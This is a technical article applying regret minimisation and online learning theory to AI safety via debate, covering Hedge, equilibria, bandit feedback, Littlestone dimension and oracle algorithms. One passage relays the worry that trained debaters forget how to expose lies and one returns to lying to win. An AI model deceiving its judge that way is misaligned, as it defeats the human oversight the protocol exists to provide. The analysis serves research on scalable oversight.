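# Regret Minimisation in AI Debate and Other Repeated Games with Too Many Possible Arguments to List

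## Debate as a repeated game, and what regret measures

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to answer, or even to check, without help. Two AI systems argue against each other, a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and training rewards that system. Regret minimisation is a branch of learning theory about repeated decisions against an unpredictable opponent. Its algorithms guarantee that a player scores almost as much, on average, as the best single choice would have scored in hindsight. When both players of a zero-sum game use them, average play approaches an equilibrium. Training by debate repeats one game many times, so regret minimisation is a natural theory to apply to it. However, most of these algorithms store a number for every available move, which is a poor fit for debate because the moves are sentences,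 and there are too many possible sentences to list.

### The protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, on an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss.

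The running example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. A debater who switches answers loses. If Alice had dropped Alaska for Hawaii on her second turn, Bob should have won, because Bali had already beaten her original answer.

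A finished debate follows one path through an enormous tree of things the two debaters could have said. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving et al.) compares this with Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate an opening move but can count the score at the end, and where one game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree. After training, nobody has to run the debate, because the user wants only the opening answer.

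The hope rests on the claim that people find lying harder than refuting a lie, and on an analogy with complexity theory. In the analogy, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation takes the human's place. By checking one unopposed answer, this judge can decide problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With a debate of polynomial length and optimal play on both sides, the same judge can decide problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

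Optimal play is a large assumption, because a winning strategy for the honest side may exist without any training process being able to find it. An equilibrium that training never reaches has no effect on the model. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most work on debate analyses the game between two debaters who already know the judge, and largely ignores that debate is a training protocol. The 2018 experiment did not settle whether training can find optimal play, because its agents learned nothing and chose their moves by tree search with full access to the judge. They took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge network, whose accuracy rose from 59.4% on six random pixels to 88.9% on six pixels from a debate. Irving and his co-authors wrote that they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge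 stably to optimal play, and regret minimisation supplies part of one.

### The game as a matrix

A smaller version of the vacation debate fits on the page. Irving and his co-authors suggest simultaneous statements as one remedy for any advantage in speaking first or second, so suppose that Alice and Bob, having answered Alaska and Bali, each file one statement at the same moment. Alice files an objection to Bali, about the passport, the price or the heat. Bob files a defence, which is either fast passports, a cheap package or a sea breeze. The judge sides with Alice unless Bob's defence happens to meet the objection she raised. (The payoffs are invented for illustration.)

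| Alice's probability of winning | Bob: fast passports | Bob: cheap package | Bob: sea breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: passport | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice: price | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice: heat | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Call this table $A$, with entry $A(i,j)$ for Alice's action $i$ and Bob's action $j$. Bob's payoff is one minus Alice's. Subtracting a half from both makes the game zero-sum in the strict sense and changes nobody's incentives. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. If Alice plays the mixed strategy $x$ and Bob plays $y$, her expected payoff is

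$$x^\top A y=\sum_i\sum_j x(i)\,A(i,j)\,y(j).$$

If Alice always raises the same objection, she loses every time to a Bob who anticipates it. If she picks among the three at random, she wins two times in three whatever Bob files. If Bob picks at random, she also wins two times in three, whichever objection she raises. When both pick at random, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium, and the value of the game is two thirds.

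*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same model for real debates. Two players each have $N$ actions and play for $T$ rounds. The table is much larger, however, because the actions are all the sentences of a certain length, so $N=2^n$, where $n$ is the length of the response and can run to hundreds or thousands. Elad Hazan, a co-author, gave an example in his talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization* (2023). Two AIs argue over which of two programs to use. One points to a vulnerability, and the other replies that it is a rare case. To a theorist, this is a game with perhaps $2^{1000}$ strategies.

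In the small example, each action is one argument. When debaters take turns, Bob hears Alice before he replies, so each column of the table must instead be a complete debating policy that fixes his reply to every possible transcript so far. Alice's rows must be policies too. The table also stays fixed for all $T$ rounds, so either the question is the same each time, or each policy must cover a range of questions and $A(i,j)$ is its average success over them.

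### External regret

After $T$ rounds, Alice can look back and ask how she would have done by raising one objection every time. Her external regret is the total payoff of the best such objection minus what she in fact received:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_k^\top A y_t-\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t^\top A y_t .$$

Here $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the two strategies in round $t$, and $e_k$ is the strategy that always plays action $k$. We can compute regret by hand for a five-round game.

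| Round | Bob files | Alice files | Alice receives | Passport would pay | Price would pay | Heat would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast passports | passport | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | cheap package | price | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | cheap package | heat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | sea breeze | heat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | fast passports | price | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

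The best single objection was the heat, worth 4. Alice received 2, so her regret is 2, or 0.4 per round.

The benchmark is modest because it never switches arguments. If Alice had filed heat, passport, heat, price, heat, she would have won all five rounds and her regret would have been minus 1. The benchmark is also slightly unrealistic because it holds Bob's moves fixed. If Bob had faced the heat objection five times running, he would presumably have thought of the sea breeze before round 4. Regret therefore measures whether the record of play contains a simple pattern that Alice failed to exploit, not what she would have won by behaving differently against a live opponent. A no-regret algorithm is a rule of play whose regret divided by $T$ goes to zero whatever the opponent does.

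### Hedge

Follow the leader, the rule of playing whichever action has done best so far, is not a no-regret algorithm. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard counterexample. Two actions alternate between succeeding and failing, and the first round is arranged so that whichever action is ahead fails in the next round. A player who follows the leader therefore fails in every round from the second on, while either action alone would have failed about half the time. Regret after $T$ rounds is about $T/2$, so the average regret per round does not approach zero.

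Hedge avoids the trap by shifting probability gradually. It starts from equal probabilities, and after each round it multiplies the probability of every action by an exponential of what that action would have paid:

$$x_{t+1}(i)=\frac{x_t(i)\,e^{\eta u_t(i)}}{\sum_k x_t(k)\,e^{\eta u_t(k)}},\qquad u_t=Ay_t .$$

The number $\eta>0$ is the learning rate. A very large $\eta$ turns Hedge back into following the leader. The update uses the payoff of every action, including those the player did not choose. Freund and Schapire applied the method to repeated games in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) and used it to give a simple new proof of the min-max theorem, the result that a zero-sum game has a single value both sides can secure.

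Suppose Alice had used Hedge against the same five moves by Bob, with $\eta=\ln 2$, so that each win doubles an objection's weight. In round 1 the weights are 1, 1, 1 and she wins with probability 2/3. Bob's fast passports beat only the passport objection, so the other two weights double, and in round 2 the weights are 1, 2, 2 and she wins with probability 3/5. In the last three rounds the weights are 2, 2, 4, then 4, 2, 8, then 8, 4, 8, and her chances of winning are 3/4, 3/7 and 3/5. Her expected number of wins is about 3.05 and her regret is about 0.95, less than half what it was before.

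The general bound takes three steps, which de Rooij and his co-authors present in terms of losses and which read as follows for payoffs between 0 and 1. Define a slightly inflated payoff for each round,

$$m_t=\tfrac1\eta\ln\sum_i x_t(i)\,e^{\eta u_t(i)} .$$

Because the normalising factors in the update cancel from one round to the next, these add up to $\frac1\eta\ln\big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{\eta U(i)}\big)$, where $U(i)$ is the total payoff action $i$ would have earned. Keeping only the largest term of that sum shows that the total is at least $\max_i U(i)-\frac{\ln N}{\eta}$. And by a standard inequality of Hoeffding's, $m_t$ exceeds the player's true expected payoff in round $t$ by at most $\eta/8$. Putting the pieces together,

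$$\text{Regret}(T)\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8},$$

and the choice $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes the right-hand side equal to $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. This matches the lower bound for the worst case. A player who does not know $T$ in advance can guess it, restart with a doubled guess whenever the rounds run out, and pay only a constant factor for it.

Average regret under Hedge is thus at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$. With three arguments, 220 rounds bring this bound down to 0.05. With $2^{1000}$ arguments, it takes about 139,000 rounds, because the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of arguments. However, the computation in each round grows in proportion to $N$, since Hedge updates all $N$ probabilities.

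An algorithm with a better worst-case regret bound does not always learn faster. Christian Kroer's lecture notes, *AI, Games, and Markets*, compare several no-regret algorithms on random matrix games with 100 to 500 actions per player. A method with a $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ bound of the same form as Hedge's did much worse than methods whose bounds grow with $\sqrt{N}$.

### From low regret to equilibrium

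Now let both debaters learn. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages of their strategies over the $T$ rounds, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ for their average regrets. Alice wants $x^\top Ay$ large and Bob wants it small, so by the definition of regret

$$\max_x x^\top A\bar y-\frac1T\sum_t x_t^\top Ay_t=e_1,\qquad \frac1T\sum_t x_t^\top Ay_t-\min_y \bar x^\top Ay=e_2 .$$

Add the two. The payoffs that the players actually received cancel, which leaves

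$$\max_x x^\top A\bar y-\min_y\bar x^\top Ay=e_1+e_2 .$$

The first term is the most Alice could win against Bob's average strategy, and the second is the least her own average strategy could win against any strategy of Bob's. The payoff $\bar x^\top A\bar y$ lies between them, so neither player can gain more than $e_1+e_2$ by abandoning their average strategy. The two average strategies therefore form an $(e_1+e_2)$-approximate Nash equilibrium. *Learning in games* (Farina, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives much the same argument. If both sides use Hedge, the gap between the two terms is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$. Each debater only has to keep its own regret low, and can do so without knowing the table or modelling the other debater.

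The guarantee covers the average strategies, but the last round's strategies can do much worse. Suppose that Alice rotates through the passport, price and heat objections, always making the same one within a round, and the training run stops on heat. Her average strategy over the run is the equilibrium mixture, which wins two times in three against anyone. Her last-round strategy always objects to the heat, so it loses every debate to a Bob who has noticed.

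With a fixed learning rate, the average strategies in zero-sum games come close to equilibrium, but the day-to-day strategies move away from any equilibrium that gives every action some probability, such as the uniform equilibrium of the vacation game. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) starts from this contrast. Irving and his co-authors feared something similar for debate: both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. A low-regret learner could repeat such cycles forever and still satisfy the theorem. Using the theorem's guarantee therefore requires playing the average, for instance by picking a past round at random for each new debate and playing that round's strategy. This is trivial when the strategy is a table of probabilities, but with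 trained networks it means keeping old versions or training a new network to imitate their mixture.

### When payoffs do not cancel

The proof required Bob's payoff to be the negative of Alice's. If the judge gives each debater a separate score, or a third debater joins, the payoffs no longer cancel, and low regret no longer leads to a Nash equilibrium. Chen and colleagues therefore let each player have a separate payoff matrix. Low regret still constrains the joint record of play, which is the distribution $p$ over pairs of actions $(i,j)$ obtained by choosing a past round at random and noting both players' actions.

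Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains such distributions through a coordinator who draws a pair from $p$ and privately recommends one action to each player. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action and ignoring the coordinator:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[A(i,j)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_p[A(k,j)]\quad\text{for every action }k,$$

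with the matching condition for the other player. It is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains even after hearing the recommendation, so that the inequality holds with $k$ replaced by $\phi(i)$ for any rule $\phi$ that maps recommended actions to other actions. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, offers the traffic light as a familiar case. A driver who sees green can infer that the other driver sees red, and both do best to obey. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the two recommendations are independent of each other.

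An altered game of rock-paper-scissors in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) separates all three ideas. A win pays 1 and a loss costs 1, as usual, but a tie costs both players 6. (One might think of a judge who punishes both debaters for making the same point.)

Suppose the coordinator tosses a coin to decide which player is told to play scissors and which is told to play paper. Each player averages 0 by following the instructions. A player who instead commits to one move in advance averages 0 with rock, −7/2 with paper and −5/2 with scissors. None of these is better than following the instructions, so the coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But it is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper knows that the opponent has scissors and can turn a loss into a win by switching to rock.

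An even mixture of all six pairs without a tie is a correlated equilibrium. A player told to play paper faces rock or scissors with equal probability, and averages 0 by obeying, −5/2 by switching to rock and −7/2 by switching to scissors. The mixture is not a Nash equilibrium, because independent players cannot avoid ties as the coordinator does. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses uniformly and independently, and both average −2. If two players start from rock against scissors and take turns best-responding to each other, they cycle through the six pairs forever, and the frequencies of the pairs they play converge to the correlated equilibrium.

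Each type of equilibrium corresponds to a type of regret. In the coin-toss record, a player's external regret is zero because no fixed action does better, yet replacing paper with rock would have gained 2 in half of the rounds. Internal regret is the most a player could have gained by replacing one particular action with another every time it came up, which here is 1 per round. Swap regret allows every action to be replaced at once, each with its own substitute. Farina proves that, for any class of deviations, a player can gain no more by deviating from the record of play than that player's average regret for the class. Low external regret for everyone therefore gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, and low internal or swap regret gives an approximate correlated equilibrium. The link between internal regret and correlated equilibrium took longer to find. According to *The Hidden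 Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025), Hannan had algorithms for external regret in 1957 and Aumann proposed correlated equilibrium in 1974, but Foster and Vohra introduced internal regret only in 1997, and Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that minimising it leads to correlated equilibrium.

In a strictly zero-sum debate, minimising external regret is enough, because in any coarse correlated equilibrium each side's expected payoff is the value of the game, and the two players' separate average strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

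## What becomes infeasible as the number of possible arguments grows

Hedge would be enough for each side in a zero-sum debate if it were feasible to run. It needs rounds of play, computation in each round, memory carried between rounds, and feedback on how well each argument would have done. Of these, only the number of rounds grows slowly with $N$.

Suppose an argument is a string of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text. Then there are $N=2^{1000}$ possible arguments, and $\ln N$ is about 693. Hedge's bound on average regret, $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$, falls to 0.1 after about 35,000 rounds, which is not many for a training run.

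### Computation and memory

Hedge's table, however, has about $10^{301}$ entries to update in every round, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. According to *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015), methods of this kind need total computation of about $N/\epsilon^2$ to reach an average regret of $\epsilon$, and no algorithm can avoid the factor of $N$ if it can only look up payoffs one at a time. Suppose, for example, that one argument wins every debate and all the others lose. With no other information about the arguments, a learner has to check half of them, on average, to find the winner. An oracle that names the best argument in one step generally reduces the factor only to about $\sqrt N$.

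Memory is a less rigid constraint. The weight that Hedge gives to argument $i$ depends only on $U(i)$, the total that $i$ would have earned, which depends only on what the opponent has said. A debater who can compute payoffs could therefore store Bob's 35,000 arguments (about four megabytes) instead of the table, and compute any single weight when she needs it. But she still has to draw an argument in proportion to its weight, and in general this means searching all $N$ of them. Chen and colleagues therefore count a mixed strategy as usable only if a procedure can sample from it in time that grows with $\log N$. This is possible for a single argument, a mixture of a few arguments, and the uniform distribution over all of them, but not for most distributions.

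Keeping the transcript works because one short statement by Bob fixes the payoff of every argument Alice could have made. If the payoffs in each round can be arbitrary, no record that short can determine them all. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, proved that storage of about $\sqrt N$ is then both necessary and sufficient for a learner's average regret to vanish against an opponent who reacts to the learner's past choices. Their lower bound restricts only what the learner keeps between rounds and allows unlimited working memory within a round. In the example, $\sqrt N$ is about $10^{150}$.

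If the opponent has fixed every move in advance, the learner needs much less storage, but using less storage requires more rounds. With storage $S$, the best achievable regret is about $\sqrt{NT/S}$. A learner who can store a billion numbers would need about $10^{294}$ rounds to bring average regret down to 0.1.

### Feedback

Hedge also requires full-information feedback, meaning that after each round Alice learns what each of her possible arguments would have scored. But a judge who reads a debate scores only the argument Alice made. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, after a gambler who sees the payout of only the slot machine they just played.

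A standard remedy, described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, is to run Hedge on estimates of the missing payoffs. The estimate for the chosen argument is its payoff divided by the probability of choosing it, and the estimate for every other argument is zero. Suppose that Alice plays passport, price and heat with probabilities 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, and that Bob files the cheap package. If she draws passport, she wins, and the estimates for the three arguments are 5, 0 and 0. If she draws price, she loses, and all three are 0. If she draws heat, she wins, and they are 0, 0 and 5/2. Averaged over her draws, the estimates are 1, 0 and 1, which are the three arguments' actual payoffs.

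The estimates are correct on average, but they become noisier as $N$ grows. If Alice chooses uniformly among $2^{1000}$ arguments, her estimate for a winning argument is $2^{1000}$ in the rare round when she draws it and zero in every other round. This method guarantees regret of order $\sqrt{NT\ln N}$, and no method can do much better, because for every learner there is an opponent who forces regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$. An average regret of 0.1 therefore takes on the order of $10^{303}$ rounds, where Hedge with full information needed 35,000. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) shows that a learner with bandit feedback also can't, in general, benefit when all the actions in a round would have scored within a narrow band of each other, as a learner with full information can.

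In a middle case, the learner finds out how $M$ of the $N$ actions would have done. For example, a debater might draft a thousand arguments and show them all to the judge. *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) gives an algorithm for this case with regret of order $\sqrt{(N/M)\,T\ln N}$. Even with a million drafts in every round, the 1,000-bit example would still take about $10^{300}$ rounds. The number of rounds needed falls in proportion to the number of arguments scored, but no judge can score a noticeable fraction of $2^{1000}$ arguments.

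To do better, Alice has to work out how the arguments she didn't make would have fared. If both sides file at the same moment, she knows Bob's statement and lacks only the judge's ruling on a different pair of statements, so she needs a model of the judge. This could be a copy of the judge, if the judge is a neural network, or a network trained to predict a person's verdicts. When the debaters take turns, she also needs a model of Bob, because he would have replied differently if she had raised the price instead of the passport. A model of the judge is least reliable on arguments unlike any that the judge has scored, and these make up nearly all of the $2^{1000}$.

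Chen and his co-authors and Buzaglo and colleagues assume this knowledge, since their debaters can consult the payoff matrix through an oracle. Lechner and colleagues contrast this with their own model, in which the debaters don't know the judge and receive a single verdict per round, each time on a new question. Even if Alice knew the judge perfectly, she would still have to calculate $N$ payoffs in each round, so she would be short of computation instead of feedback.

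### What counts as an action

So far, an action has been one statement. Chen et al. treat actions as sentences, while Buzaglo et al. treat them as whole arguments. For the bounds above, these differ only in length. An argument of 10,000 bits makes $\ln N$ ten times as large, and Hedge then needs about 350,000 rounds. Under either definition, external regret compares the debater with someone who says the same thing in every round.

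That comparison is useless if the question changes from round to round. "Your passport won't arrive in time" may win the debate about Bali but not one about a medical diagnosis. If no fixed sentence would have won more than 1% of a varied set of debates, a debater who wins 1% of them has no regret. Regret is only meaningful here if the benchmark is a complete debating policy, which was already necessary when debaters take turns.

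Policies are far more numerous than messages. Suppose that there are $M$ possible messages, that the question is fixed, and that $k$ messages come before Alice's turn. She could then face any of $M^k$ histories. A policy picks one of the $M$ messages for each history, so for this one turn she has $M^{M^k}$ policies to choose from. The numbers grow quickly even when, as in the vacation game, there are only three possible messages:

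| Earlier messages | Histories | Policies | $\ln N$ | Rounds for average regret 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27 | 3.3 | 165 |
| 2 | 9 | 19,683 | 9.9 | 495 |
| 3 | 27 | $7.6\times10^{12}$ | 29.7 | 1,480 |
| 4 | 81 | $4.4\times10^{38}$ | 89.0 | 4,450 |

With 1,000-bit messages and a single earlier message, $\ln N$ is about $7\times10^{303}$. Hedge would need about $4\times10^{305}$ rounds, which is infeasible even though the number of rounds grows only in proportion to $\ln N$.

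Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, average regret can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. Hedge's bound on average regret stays above 1 until $T$ passes $(\ln N)/2$. For unrestricted policies in a debate of even two messages, that is more rounds than could take place, so every guarantee of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ is vacuous. This includes the guarantees for algorithms that use an oracle to reduce the computation in each round, and the guarantee, derived from these bounds, that average play approaches an equilibrium.

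Regret minimisation can still be feasible when $\ln N$ is large, provided the whole game tree is small enough to store. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, note that a tree of size $n$ typically has about $e^n$ policies, so $\ln N$ is roughly $n$, up to a constant factor. Methods that decompose regret over the tree can then find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in $n$. In a debate, though, $n$ is at least $M^k$, which grows exponentially with $k$.

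The other option is to compare the debater with a smaller class of policies. Dagan and his co-authors mention games in which an action is a setting of a neural network's parameters. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can implement at most $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ policies. This makes $\ln N$ about $1.1\times10^{10}$, and Hedge would need some 550 billion rounds. That number is finite but a poor guide to practice, since networks of this size learn useful behaviour from far fewer examples.

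Even under bandit feedback, a verdict on one message is evidence about every policy that would have sent it. For $N$ policies that choose among $K$ messages, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$, with a nearly matching lower bound. Bandit feedback thus multiplies the number of rounds needed by roughly $K$, however many policies there are. This makes learning infeasible if $K$ is $2^{1000}$. If something had already narrowed Alice's choice to ten candidate messages, the factor would be only ten.

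### Measures of size that do not count actions

Counting actions treats each one as unrelated to the others. If their payoffs are related, trying one gives information about the others, and regret can be low even when the number of actions is infinite. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) covers the case where each action is a point in a $d$-dimensional cube and the payoff is a linear function of its coordinates. With bandit feedback, the best achievable regret is of order $d\sqrt T$. If a judge's score were a weighted sum of 100 features of an argument, reaching an average regret of 0.1 would take on the order of a million rounds, however many arguments there were. Real judges' scores are presumably not linear in any known set of features, so debate needs a more general measure.

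The Littlestone dimension applies to any class of functions that give yes-or-no answers. In a debate that ends in a win or a loss, each of Alice's actions is such a function, because it assigns a win or a loss to each of Bob's actions. The dimension is defined by a guessing game. In each round, an opponent asks a question, the learner predicts the answer, and the opponent announces the correct one. At least one function in the class must agree with all the answers announced so far. The dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force.

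Suppose that a passport takes one, two, three or four weeks to arrive, and that the questions all have the form "Will it arrive within $x$ weeks?" The class contains four functions, one for each delay. The opponent first asks about two weeks. If the announced answer is yes, delays of one and two weeks remain possible, and the opponent next asks about one week. If the answer is no, delays of three and four weeks remain, and the next question is about three weeks. These questions form a tree with one question at the root, one on each of its two branches, and four leaves below them:

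- yes, then yes: one week
- yes, then no: two weeks
- no, then yes: three weeks
- no, then no: four weeks

Whatever the learner predicts, the opponent can announce the opposite and still end at a leaf that fits one of the delays, so the learner makes two mistakes. A third level of questions would create eight leaves, but there are only four functions to fit them.

The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind in which every path from the root to a leaf agrees with some function in the class. For the passport class it is 2. As *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) recounts, Littlestone proved that this depth is also the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee. It is never more than $\log_2 N$, because a learner can side with the majority of the functions still possible, so that each mistake eliminates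 at least half of them. For 1,000-bit arguments, the dimension is therefore at most 1,000. Daga and Ramu (2026) show in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* that the dimension of any chain of thresholds like the passport class is $\log_2 N$ rounded down, so counting the functions gives an accurate bound for these classes.

Other classes are much simpler than their size suggests. Suppose the vacation game is enlarged so that Alice has one objection for every whole number and Bob has one matching defence for each objection. $N$ is now infinite, and so is Hedge's bound, but the dimension is only 1. To see why, consider a learner who must predict whether an unknown objection beats each defence that an opponent names. The learner predicts a win every time until its first mistake, which reveals the matching defence and so identifies the objection. It never makes a second mistake.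 *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) uses the mirror image of this class, in which each function returns yes for a single number. Alice hardly needs to learn anything in the enlarged game. If she picks at random from her first hundred objections, no defence beats her more than 1% of the time.

Some infinite games have no equilibrium for a learning algorithm to approach, and their Littlestone dimension is infinite. In another example from Hanneke and his co-authors, Alice and Bob each name a whole number, and the larger number wins. A debate would work this way if the judge always sided with whoever cited more studies. Whatever distribution Alice uses, Bob can name a number so large that he almost always wins, and she can do the same to him, so no equilibrium exists. They prove that a win-or-lose game has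 a well-defined value unless its table contains triangular blocks of unlimited size that follow the same pattern as this number game.

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) that the best achievable regret with full information is of order $\sqrt{LT}$ over $T$ rounds for a class of dimension $L$. Constants aside, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 100 rounds when $L=1$ and about 100,000 when $L=1{,}000$. The learner in this theorem may make predictions that match no function in the class, but a debater has to play one of her own actions. Hanneke and his co-authors showed that randomising over functions in the class achieves the same regret up to a logarithmic factor.

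A debating policy chooses among many messages, not just between yes and no. *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) extends the $\sqrt{LT}$ result to such functions, again up to logarithmic factors. The extension doesn't help if a policy may send any message in any history, because the opponent can then present a new history each time, and the dimension is $M^k$, the number of histories. The empty bounds for these unrestricted policies reflect a real difficulty, since success in one history is no evidence about the next. The extension also assumes that the learner sees the right answer after each round, but a judge who rejects one message doesn't reveal which message would have won. Lechner and her co-authors define a separate quantity, the debate learning dimension, for learners who see only the judge's verdicts.

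If the judge reports a probability instead of a verdict, the corresponding measure is the sequential fat-shattering dimension. Its tree has a cut-off value at every node. Functions that follow one branch must lie above the cut-off by at least a chosen margin, and those that follow the other must lie below it by at least the same margin. Differences in score smaller than the margin don't add to the dimension. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) defines the dimension of a game as the largest dimension for any of its players. Earlier work cited in the paper showed that players can learn an equilibrium of an infinite game if this dimension is finite.

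These results limit the number of rounds but not the computation in each round. Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm, which achieves the minimum number of mistakes, groups the remaining functions by their answer to the current question, calculates the Littlestone dimension of each group, and gives the answer of the group with the larger dimension. Assos and his co-authors call learning algorithms that rely on this procedure "utterly useless for any practical applications" because the dimensions are so hard to calculate. Daga and Ramu report that researchers know the exact dimension of only a handful of natural classes, and the set of policies that a language model can implement is not one of them.

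Even a learner with unlimited time is restricted to following an algorithm. Hasrati and Ben-David (2023) proved in *On Computable Online Learning* that when the learner must be computable, the Littlestone dimension no longer gives the optimal number of mistakes.

Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, studied learners who don't know the function class in advance but can ask an oracle for the function in it that best fits any set of labelled examples. For some classes of dimension $L$, every such learner makes on the order of $2^L$ mistakes, while a learner who knew the class would make $L$. With a dimension of 10, this is about a thousand mistakes instead of ten. With a dimension of 1,000, the maximum for 1,000-bit arguments, it is about $2^{1000}$ instead of 1,000. If no function in the class fits all the answers, the regret over $T$ rounds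 is at least of order $\sqrt{2^L T}$.

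## Algorithms that ask an oracle for the best reply

Hedge keeps a number for every argument to decide which one to make next. Alice wouldn't need this table of numbers if she could choose her next argument another way. Learning theorists study this possibility with oracles, which are subroutines assumed to answer one kind of question in a single step, without specifying how. Chen and colleagues propose oracles as a model of AI systems, since a capable language model might simply produce the strongest reply to an opponent when asked.

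They distinguish two kinds. Write $U_t(i)=\sum_{s\le t}e_i^\top A y_s$ for the total that argument $i$ would have earned against Bob's first $t$ moves. A pure optimisation oracle takes Bob's moves as input and returns the argument with the highest total:

$$\mathbb{O}^{\text{pure}}(y_1,\dots,y_t)=\arg\max_i\,U_t(i).$$

A smooth optimisation oracle adds a random number $r(i)$ to the total of every argument before it picks the highest:

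$$\mathbb{O}^{\text{smooth}}(y_1,\dots,y_t)=\arg\max_i\,\big[U_t(i)+r(i)\big].$$

After the first four rounds of the vacation game, the passport, price and heat objections had totals of 3, 2 and 3. A pure oracle would return passport or heat. If a smooth oracle drew 0.3, 2.2 and −0.6, the totals would become 3.3, 4.2 and 2.4, and it would return price, which had the lowest original total. The smooth oracle is nevertheless far more useful to a learner.

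### Replying to the past

With a pure oracle, the obvious strategy is to play the best reply to everything Bob has done so far. This is follow the leader, so de Rooij et al.'s counterexample also applies here, even though the oracle's answers are all correct. In a numerical version, Alice has two arguments. Their payoffs are 0.5 and 0 in round 1, then alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

| Round | Totals before the round | Oracle returns | Payoffs this round | Alice receives |
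|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | either | 0.5, 0 | at most 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0 | first | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1 | second | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5, 1 | first | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5, 2 | second | 1, 0 | 0 |

Over 101 rounds, always using the first argument would have earned 50.5, and always using the second would have earned 50. Alice has earned at most 0.5, so her regret is at least 50. The two arguments' totals never differ by more than half a point, so there is almost no reason to prefer either, but the oracle always returns the one that is ahead.

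Bob seems to know Alice's algorithm in this example. In debate training he would be another learner, perhaps one who also chooses the best reply to his opponent's past play. When both players do this, it is called fictitious play, and according to Hazan and Koren, Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. So two debaters with pure oracles would eventually reach equilibrium, but perhaps not in any feasible time.

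### The limits of a pure oracle

Hazan and Koren worked out how long it takes. In their model, a learner can look up the payoff of any pair of moves in one step, and can also call a pure oracle in one step on any weighted list of the opponent's moves. They count total running time instead of rounds, and they proved both an upper and a lower bound:

- There is an algorithm that brings expected average regret down to $\epsilon$ in total time of order $\sqrt N/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The time it spends on each round is only logarithmic in size, and after $T$ rounds its average regret is of order $N^{1/4}/\sqrt T$, again up to logarithms.
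- No algorithm, even a randomised one, can guarantee expected average regret below $\frac12$ in total time of smaller order than $\sqrt N$.

For 1,000-bit arguments, even $\sqrt N$ is about $3\times10^{150}$ steps.

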